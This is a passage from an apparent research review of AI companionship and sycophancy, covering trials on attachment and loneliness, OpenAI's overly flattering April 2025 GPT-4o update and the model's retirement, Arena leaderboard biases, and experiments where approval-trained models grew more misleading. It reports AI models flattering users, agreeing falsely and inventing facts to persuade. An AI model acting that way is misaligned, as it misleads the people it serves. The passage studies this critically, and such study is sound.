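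The team estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over time, using separation distress as the measure of wanting. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. This last group was about four percentage points larger among people who had a relationship-seeking model than among those who had a reserved one, or one additional person in every 23. The difference was one in every 11 between people who discussed their emotions with a relationship-seeking model and people who debated policy with a reserved one.

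Being in the 23% does not make someone an addict, though, since the classification depends only on whether each trend rose or fell, and a slight change in each was enough. Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model. In nearly half of the sample, liking and wanting grew together, which is the healthy pattern.

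The team added a test that relied less on self-reports. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either spend a few extra minutes saying goodbye to the model or finish at once. About 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high among people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. However, relationship-seeking versions as a group did not produce significantly more goodbyes than reserved ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 16% felt worse about it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

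Growing attachment is a concern unless the relationship does people good. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined them into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to either score. The margin of error on emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm is unlikely in the general population, although the average could hide a serious effect on a few vulnerable people. Conversations about personal matters left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than conversations about policy did. The improvement in mood after each conversation also shrank over the month.

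On average, participants still saw the model as more tool than friend, but relationship-seeking moved them toward "friend" more than it moved any other rating in the table. It also made them somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious, though a single session did not have this effect. These changes matter for honesty because whether AI can be conscious is an open question, and a model that claims to have had a childhood or a weekend gives people false evidence about it. The trial didn't test whether people who saw the model as a friend checked its answers less, so any effect on oversight of particular mistakes is a guess.

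### Heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the study, after adjusting for their starting levels.

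However, the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot heavily, rather than heavy use making them lonelier. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found some support for both explanations. People who used social chatbots more felt more isolated later, and people who felt less connected used them more later.

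"Heavy" use was also modest. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants received $100 for completing the study, so many of them may have used ChatGPT more for the payment than for company. People who spend hours a day with a companion could respond very differently.

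The comparison between voices did use random assignment, and it complicates the idea that a more humanlike product does more harm. People with the engaging voice used it the most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. At equal amounts of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than the text users. But the voice led people to talk for longer, and comparing the groups at equal use leaves out any effect of that extra time. For both voices, the advantage over text shrank as daily use grew.

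### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Makers of companion apps present them as a remedy for loneliness, and some trials support this. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), whose lead researcher also led the goodbye study, reported that a chatbot reduced loneliness more than people expected, mainly by making them feel heard. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), a trial of 296 first-semester students, had less favorable results, even though the researchers based their chatbot's design on principles from relationship science. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes another trial, with 183 participants, that found no overall effect.

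The largest experiment also had the most negative results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports for Fortune that 12,365 people took part and that those in the AI group enjoyed their conversations. But they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users.

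| Trial | Length | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 2024 | One session | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell as much as with a person, and more than with YouTube |
| The same | 7 days | A control group | Fell |
| Li and colleagues | 14 days | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | Fell no more than with the journal |
| The 183-person trial | 21 days | Word games | No difference |
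| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Life as usual | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI | One day without AI | Fell slightly without AI |

The favorable results come from the shortest trials, which measured loneliness before and after people talked to the chatbot. A conversation can ease loneliness for an evening and still leave it unchanged or worse after a month. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that mood improved after each session but wellbeing did not.

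The choice of comparison matters as much as the length of the trial, because a chatbot is more likely to outperform doing nothing than to outperform another person. In the student trial, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a randomly chosen peer and by about 2% among those who used either the chatbot or the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A chatbot could still help someone who has no peer to text. In the trial that compared a companion with word games, the games were more habit-forming four weeks after the trial ended, which counts against treating companions as uniquely addictive.

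The control group in the French study carried on as before, so a demanding comparison can't explain the result. But the other participants were instructed to confide in a chatbot every day for a month. People who turn to a companion when they want one may benefit more.

The trial in which people stopped using AI suggests that a chatbot's charm may not be the main cause of loneliness among its users. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet two weeks without AI reduced their loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group, and they met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot, and a businesslike assistant can replace these conversations as easily as a flirtatious one.

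None of these trials varied how strongly a product encouraged engagement. Kirk and colleagues came closest. They varied the model's manner while keeping conversation time roughly equal, and found no difference in social health. Optimizing for engagement might therefore do more harm by increasing the time people spend with an app than by shaping its personality. Testing this would require a trial in which the app tries to prolong use and participants decide when to stop.

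## How user approval affected the release and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI used its users' approval to train the model, to choose an update for release in April 2025, and later to decide how long to keep the model available. The April update was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI gave in to protests the first time it tried to remove the model altogether, then removed it six months later.

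### Training on millions of choices

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices. According to passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But GPT-4o was so popular that engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

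The people choosing had written the prompts themselves, and Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. It may also have been good for business. According to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, To Vima's reprint of a later Journal report, people involved in the training said OpenAI credited GPT-4o with helping to produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

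### The April 2025 update

In its post-mortem of May 2, 2025, OpenAI said it had combined several separately developed changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. They included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what that signal was.

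An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the old reward scores honest corrections 1.0 higher than flattery, the starting model gives both equally often, and the optimization pressure β is 5. After training, the assistant corrects the user 99% of the time. A change that reduces the difference in scores by 0.4 lowers this only to 95%, which testers could easily miss. After three such changes, corrections score 0.2 lower than flattery, and the assistant corrects the user just 27% of the time.

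For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Williams and colleagues had already produced harmful behavior in small models by training them on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

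### Why the release tests didn't stop it

The update went through several checks before its release, and most of the results were good.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, usage | Favorable |
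| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | – | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had no sycophancy test that new models had to pass, although its published rules already discouraged flattery and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

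The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used to help train the update. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test, whether it wins approval with better answers or with flattery.

By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the GPT‑4o update, known internally as HH, preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. This complicates the company's first explanation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But returning the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, and it also favored the update. Judging by Kirk's month-long trial, a longer test might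 not have reversed the result either.

The A/B test was also unlikely to reveal harm to vulnerable users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test of 100,000 users would include about 70 such people.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If they are right, the company had been warned specifically about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the people who tried it had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

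### Public complaints and an incomplete fix

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and people began complaining right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Another asked if they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer than they realized. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about a day.

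User feedback therefore helped cause the failure through thumbs-up ratings and exposed it through public posts. A thumbs-up records only that somebody liked an answer, while a public post shows the answer to strangers, who have no reason to be pleased by praise for someone else. Readers can also compare posts, and the praise means less once they see that ChatGPT gives it to everyone. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, though, so they don't show that most people disliked the update.

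Complaints got rid of GPT-4o's most blatant flattery, but the rollback left a milder form in the default model until August. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which had improved at mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in or around this period. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell from these cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or how much flattery contributed. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of its 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions involved GPT-4o. This is partly to be expected, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 15 months.

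OpenAI also moved slowly on a measure that would have reduced use. After the company's joint study with MIT found that the heaviest users fared worst, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea stalled for months because some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team.

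### The August 2025 reversal

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. The new default model validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints on Reddit from people who had built their work around GPT-4o and from others who had grown attached to it, including a user who said in a post with 10,000 upvotes that it had helped them through anxiety and depression.

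Within three days of the launch, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake. Paying customers regained access, and OpenAI said it would watch how many of them used the model before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

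Paying customers got GPT-4o back, but in late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. This switching reduced the risk from a model that OpenAI had felt unable to remove, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) lists it among the changes that angered GPT-4o's supporters.

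In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told OpenAI employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. At a public question-and-answer session that month, Altman, the chief executive, said that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it for now.

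### Retirement in February 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered much of what people had liked about it, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials also said internally that the company had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models.

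Supporters disputed the 0.1% figure. Only paying users could select GPT-4o, and they had to reselect it for each new chat. If 5% of users pay, for example, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users. Estimates of the number of GPT-4o users range from about 100,000 a day in Fortune to possibly hundreds of thousands in the Journal.

This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. On February 28, more than 30 people held a vigil outside its headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). By October 11, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. Other supporters wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so they could run it themselves. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version.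 This appears to be GG, the version OpenAI restored after the April failure even though it was also sycophantic. QbitAI reports that OpenAI has not responded.

Outside developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, although the company removed the version closest to ChatGPT's on February 17. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will end API access to the model on January 14, 2027. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum objected that the company didn't give the required notice.

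### What the protesters wrote

Two studies have analyzed posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. The first, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covered 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two people read and labeled every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Most posts fit none of the study's ten categories.

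Lai also used keyword lists to find posts about losing the freedom to choose a model. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made demands about rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the others. Those 31 posts were no more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that losing the choice turned private disappointment into a collective demand, but 31 posts are too few to establish this.

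Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each of these posts could count toward two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
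| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared work | 11% |

Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and 21% opposed changes to the model's behavior, including the switching of sensitive conversations to another model. These figures are provisional because Wu has not yet checked the classification of demands against a human reader's judgments. Wu did check the classification of reasons against one reader's judgments on 200 posts and found moderate to good agreement.

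Both samples consist of people who chose to post under a campaign slogan. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, so a few committed supporters could have had a large influence on the results. The studies describe what protesters argued, but they can't show how common those views were among GPT-4o's users or whether the model helped or harmed them.

### Attachment or a reasonable complaint

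One interpretation is that GPT-4o made users so attached to it that OpenAI struggled to withdraw a flawed product. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a critic named Terre argues that the campaign to keep the model was evidence of the problem, because the model had catered to users so well that they resisted its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly treats the protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability.

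The history supports part of this. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and kept it for six more months, during which Altman acknowledged that it was harming some people. Attachment was also the most common reason in Wu's data and appeared twice as often as practical reliance in Lai's. Many supporters opposed even the partial safeguard of switching sensitive conversations to another model. For some, no substitute was possible. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

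But attachment to a model doesn't prove that the model manipulates people. A few days before GPT-5's launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, which Anthropic had retired. People can also be attached to a product and still have a sound complaint about losing it. OpenAI had removed a model people were paying for without giving them notice, and Altman called that a mistake. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a complaint unrelated to affection, from a user who found that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

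Customers were also right that they had no equivalent model to switch to. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer explained that GPT-4o's character can't be reproduced because random factors change a model's personality in every training run. Customers who switched to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had designed partly in response to their feedback, lost that model too on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

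The second retirement is a rough test of the two interpretations. If users had mainly objected to the surprise and the cold replacement, the protest should have been smaller this time, because OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice and had added controls for warmth. Instead, posts with the hashtag peaked around the retirement date. But two weeks is still very short for anyone who has to rebuild their work, and the campaign was better organized by then. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o, which suggests that attachment delayed the withdrawal but couldn't prevent it once few customers were using the model.

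Giving customers more notice before a model is retired would address their complaint but make the safety problem worse. Platformer recommends that companies give at least several months' notice before they shut off a model, unless it poses a risk of catastrophic harm. GPT-4o probably wouldn't have qualified for that exception, because the reported harm was severe but affected a small share of users. A company that followed the rule would have kept GPT-4o running for months after deciding it was unsafe for some users.

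## Whether competition favors charming models

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o, but it couldn't stop a rival from offering GPT-4o's users something similar. A company that gives up a charming model may lose customers to a rival that offers one. Models across the market could therefore become more flattering even if nobody at these companies wants that.

### Selection without intent

Suppose two assistants have a million users each and attract no new ones. One keeps 90% of its users each month, and the other keeps 85%. After a year, the first has 0.9¹² = 28% of its original users and the second has 0.85¹² = 14%, so the first has about two-thirds of the remaining users. This happens even if neither company knows why its users stay or leave. Rivals will copy whatever the leader seems to be doing right, and its manner is easy to copy.

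New users change the result. If each assistant also gains 100,000 users a month, they level off at about 1,000,000 and 667,000 users, and the leader's share stops growing at 60%. If newcomers prefer whichever assistant is already more popular, the leader's share keeps growing.

This process favors dishonest models only if three things are true:

- Charm raises retention.
- Dishonesty comes with the charm.
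- Buyers can't see the dishonesty, or don't leave because of it.

### Whether people come back for flattery

Some evidence suggests that charm raises retention. OpenAI employees said that users of the flattering GPT-4o update were more likely to return each day, and participants in Cheng's experiments said they were more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for extra flattery when people's choices could have consequences.

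In the experiment, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest or how much tax someone owes. They first indicated which way they were leaning. For about two-thirds of the decisions, they then talked the decision over with a chatbot for a few minutes. One version imitated ordinary ChatGPT, while the other had an extra instruction to make people feel confident in their leaning. Afterward, they chose either the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, knowing that the choice would take effect for a random 1% of participants.

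Participants rated the more flattering version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a difference that could be due to chance. The underlying model mattered more. Participants chose GPT-5.2 again about 5 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o.

The chatbot that imitated ordinary ChatGPT was already sycophantic, though. It supported the participant's leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want. If so, competition would keep sycophancy near its present level instead of raising it. But they didn't test a chatbot more candid than usual, so the experiment can't show whether a company would lose users by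 offering one.

The usual amount of sycophancy did little harm in these decisions. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate on questions with a correct solution. The chatbot's information apparently outweighed its bias. The more flattering version neither narrowed nor widened the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed experts beforehand, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

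Few of these decisions touched anyone's self-image, which may be why the results differ from Cheng's. Someone who has just described a fight with their sister has more reason to want an ally than someone estimating a stranger's tax bill. Participants were also more eager to consult the chatbot about complex problems and problems with a correct answer than about moral ones. If people choose assistants mainly for tasks where they expect useful help, flattery will have less influence on which one they keep.

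### What voters on Arena reward

AI companies also compete for votes on the public leaderboard Arena. It has more than 10 million monthly users, who have cast over 82 million votes, according to Arena. A high rank is free publicity, so a company has a reason to give its model a manner that voters like, regardless of what its own customers need.

LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, tried to separate manner from substance by adding style to the formula that turns votes into scores:

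$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here θ is a model's underlying strength, s describes the style of its answer, measured by length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and γ is the effect of style on votes. Without the last term, a model that wins votes by writing long, heavily formatted answers gets a higher θ. When the term was included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts with the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third.

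Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and tone. A Gemini model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Voters seem to reward expressiveness in general, not only warmth.

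These adjustments can't establish that a cheerful tone wins votes by itself, because better answers may also tend to be more cheerful. Arena makes the same point about length, since an answer that explains its reasoning is both longer and better. A cheerful answer also isn't necessarily dishonest. But Arena voters also tend to favor agreement, and the tendency that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured was largest for moral claims that their grader judged invalid.

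The experimental Llama 4 Maverick shows how much a company can gain by tuning a model for voters. Meta entered it in the leaderboard in spring 2025, and it ranked near the top. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version Meta released to the public ranked only 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

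Companies could also choose versions of a model that win votes, without tuning it so openly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favored providers, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, could test many private versions on the leaderboard and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, equivalent to winning 64% of votes instead of 50%.

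Part of such a gain is luck. If ten identical models each receive 1,000 votes, chance alone puts the best about 17 points above the average. Most of a 100-point gain must therefore come from versions that voters actually like more. Picking the top-scoring version is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers, and it rewards whatever voters notice, whether accuracy or charm.

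### How Arena changed its rankings

Arena has since closed the route Meta used. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force since April 30, 2026, requires a company that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. But companies may still test several versions privately, and new votes remove only the part of the winner's score that came from luck, not the part that came from being more charming.

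Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records another bias in users' votes. In an experiment that began in March 2026, Arena turned some ordinary chats into contests between models partway through. Voters then favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. They may have preferred a familiar manner, or those models' answers may have fit the earlier conversation better. Arena now corrects for this advantage.

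Arena has also begun to rank models on how they handle people's real work. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval or have to ask again. It is harder to do well on these signals with a pleasant tone than to win votes that way, but they can also reward the wrong behavior. One signal originally gave credit to a model that fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, but none to a model that made no mistake. Arena corrected this in September.

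In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims of having finished work in people's real sessions with AI agents. Customers can therefore compare models on a kind of dishonesty that probably wouldn't show up in a single vote.

Arena still relies on people's tastes, however. Its *Product Changelog* describes automatic evaluations, introduced in July 2026, that rank models using reward models trained on millions of users' preferences. If those preferences favor charm, the automatic scores may too.

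### Competing for simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested more directly whether competition makes models dishonest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for election or posting about the news. Each task started from real material, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article.

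For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout. Afterward, GPT-4o compared new messages with the source material and flagged false or harmful content.

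The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made the model no more persuasive.

| Setting and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
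| News posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80, when the reported figure was at least 78.

The abstract describes these changes more dramatically. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024 (from 23 to 27 after rounding). Three runs of the GPT-4o check on the untrained model gave counts between 18 and 26, so the increase could easily be noise. The result is much stronger for Qwen's news posts, where the number of misleading posts rose from 17 to 49.

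Deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became somewhat more misleading but barely more persuasive, while Llama's news posts won more readers and became more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, but false claims in the election setting did not increase on average. Competition can apparently make a model less truthful, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience.

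The audiences also had no way to find out that they had been misled. El and Zou confirmed that people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's, in 56% of 925 comparisons. But nobody in that test bought the watch case, so they couldn't find out what it was made of. Real customers can return a product or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize made-up claims.

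These results may not fully apply to assistants, because sellers pay for sales models and may gain when the models mislead shoppers, at least until the shoppers complain. The person who pays for an assistant is usually the one it would mislead, and has good reason to switch once they notice.

### Whether models are becoming more charming

If competition favors charm, newer models should be more charming than older ones. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and used GPT-4.1 to rate the replies on a ten-point scale for how relationship-seeking they were. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about 0.25 points.

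That is a large change in a short time, and selection for charm would produce it. But companies may also have chosen friendlier personalities deliberately or trained on text from one another's models. If appeal to users is the cause, the rise should slow soon, because users in Kirk's month-long trial liked a moderate level best and typical models from 2025 were already partway to that level.

Sycophancy has not shown the same trend. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the considerations in the replies on each side. Every model favored the user's leaning. The earliest models did so a little less than later ones, but the increase since 2024 has been small enough to be due to chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering chatbot in the experiment. The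 measure may understate differences between models, because the researchers counted replies as balanced when the grader found no considerations in them, as was the case for about a quarter of replies.

Sycophancy in Google's models rose and then fell. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement and scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.94 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. If competition steadily pushed models toward flattery, the scores would have kept rising. However, the main judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which therefore graded its own answers and gave them the lowest average of all. The correlation between sycophancy and falsehood also rose with each generation, from 0.30 to 0.50, so sycophantic answers from the newer models were more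 likely to be untrue.

Some models with lower sycophancy scores may look more honest only because they are more stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a reliable outside source does. It reports that models which defer less to users also tend to revise their answers less in response to other information.

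How sycophantic a model appears also depends on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that two well-known tests rank the same models in opposite order. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement about facts, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation of the user. A company could truthfully advertise a low score on one test while its model did badly on the other.

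The trends in charm and sycophancy are compatible, because a model can become friendlier without agreeing with users more. But when Kirk and colleagues made a single model more relationship-seeking, it also became more sycophantic. Companies may have used other training to prevent this as their models became friendlier. If so, developers can limit the dishonesty that comes with charm, at least for the kinds of sycophancy they measure.

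### Where mistakes come to light

Whether customers punish a dishonest assistant depends largely on how soon they discover its mistakes. In the example of the two assistants, suppose the one with 90% retention owes its lead entirely to charm, but also seriously misleads one in ten of its users each month. The other misleads nobody. If a share d of the misled users find out and leave, the charming assistant keeps

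$$90\% \times (1 - 0.1\,d)$$

of its users each month. This falls to 85% when d is 0.56. Charm therefore wins unless more than about 56% of the misled users discover the mistake, blame the assistant and leave. If it misled only one user in 20, it would keep its lead even if all of them left.

Programmers often discover an assistant's mistake within minutes, because the code doesn't run or fails a test. They are also likely to use an assistant repeatedly for the same kind of task, which lets them compare it with others. A company that sells to them has a strong reason to care more about making its model correct than pleasant. But beginners may not trace a failure back to the assistant. Bo's students, for example, blamed themselves. An experienced programmer can also miss a problem that the tests don't cover.

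Businesses have a further advantage because the person who chooses an assistant often isn't the one it flatters. A manager at an accounting firm can test several models on last year's accounts and compare the results with the correct figures. The firm loses that protection if the manager instead asks the staff which assistant they like best.

Retention is a very weak measure of honesty in markets for everyday advice, where errors can take much longer to appear. The café owner might learn after six months that her budget didn't work, long after the company had counted her as a satisfied user because she returned on day 30. Even then, she might blame the rent or the weather. Someone whose assistant wrongly took their side in a family quarrel may never find out, because they won't see how an apology would have gone.

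Competition is least likely to reduce flattery in companion apps. Charm is part of what customers pay for, and a user can enjoy a companion for years without asking it a question that has a correct answer.

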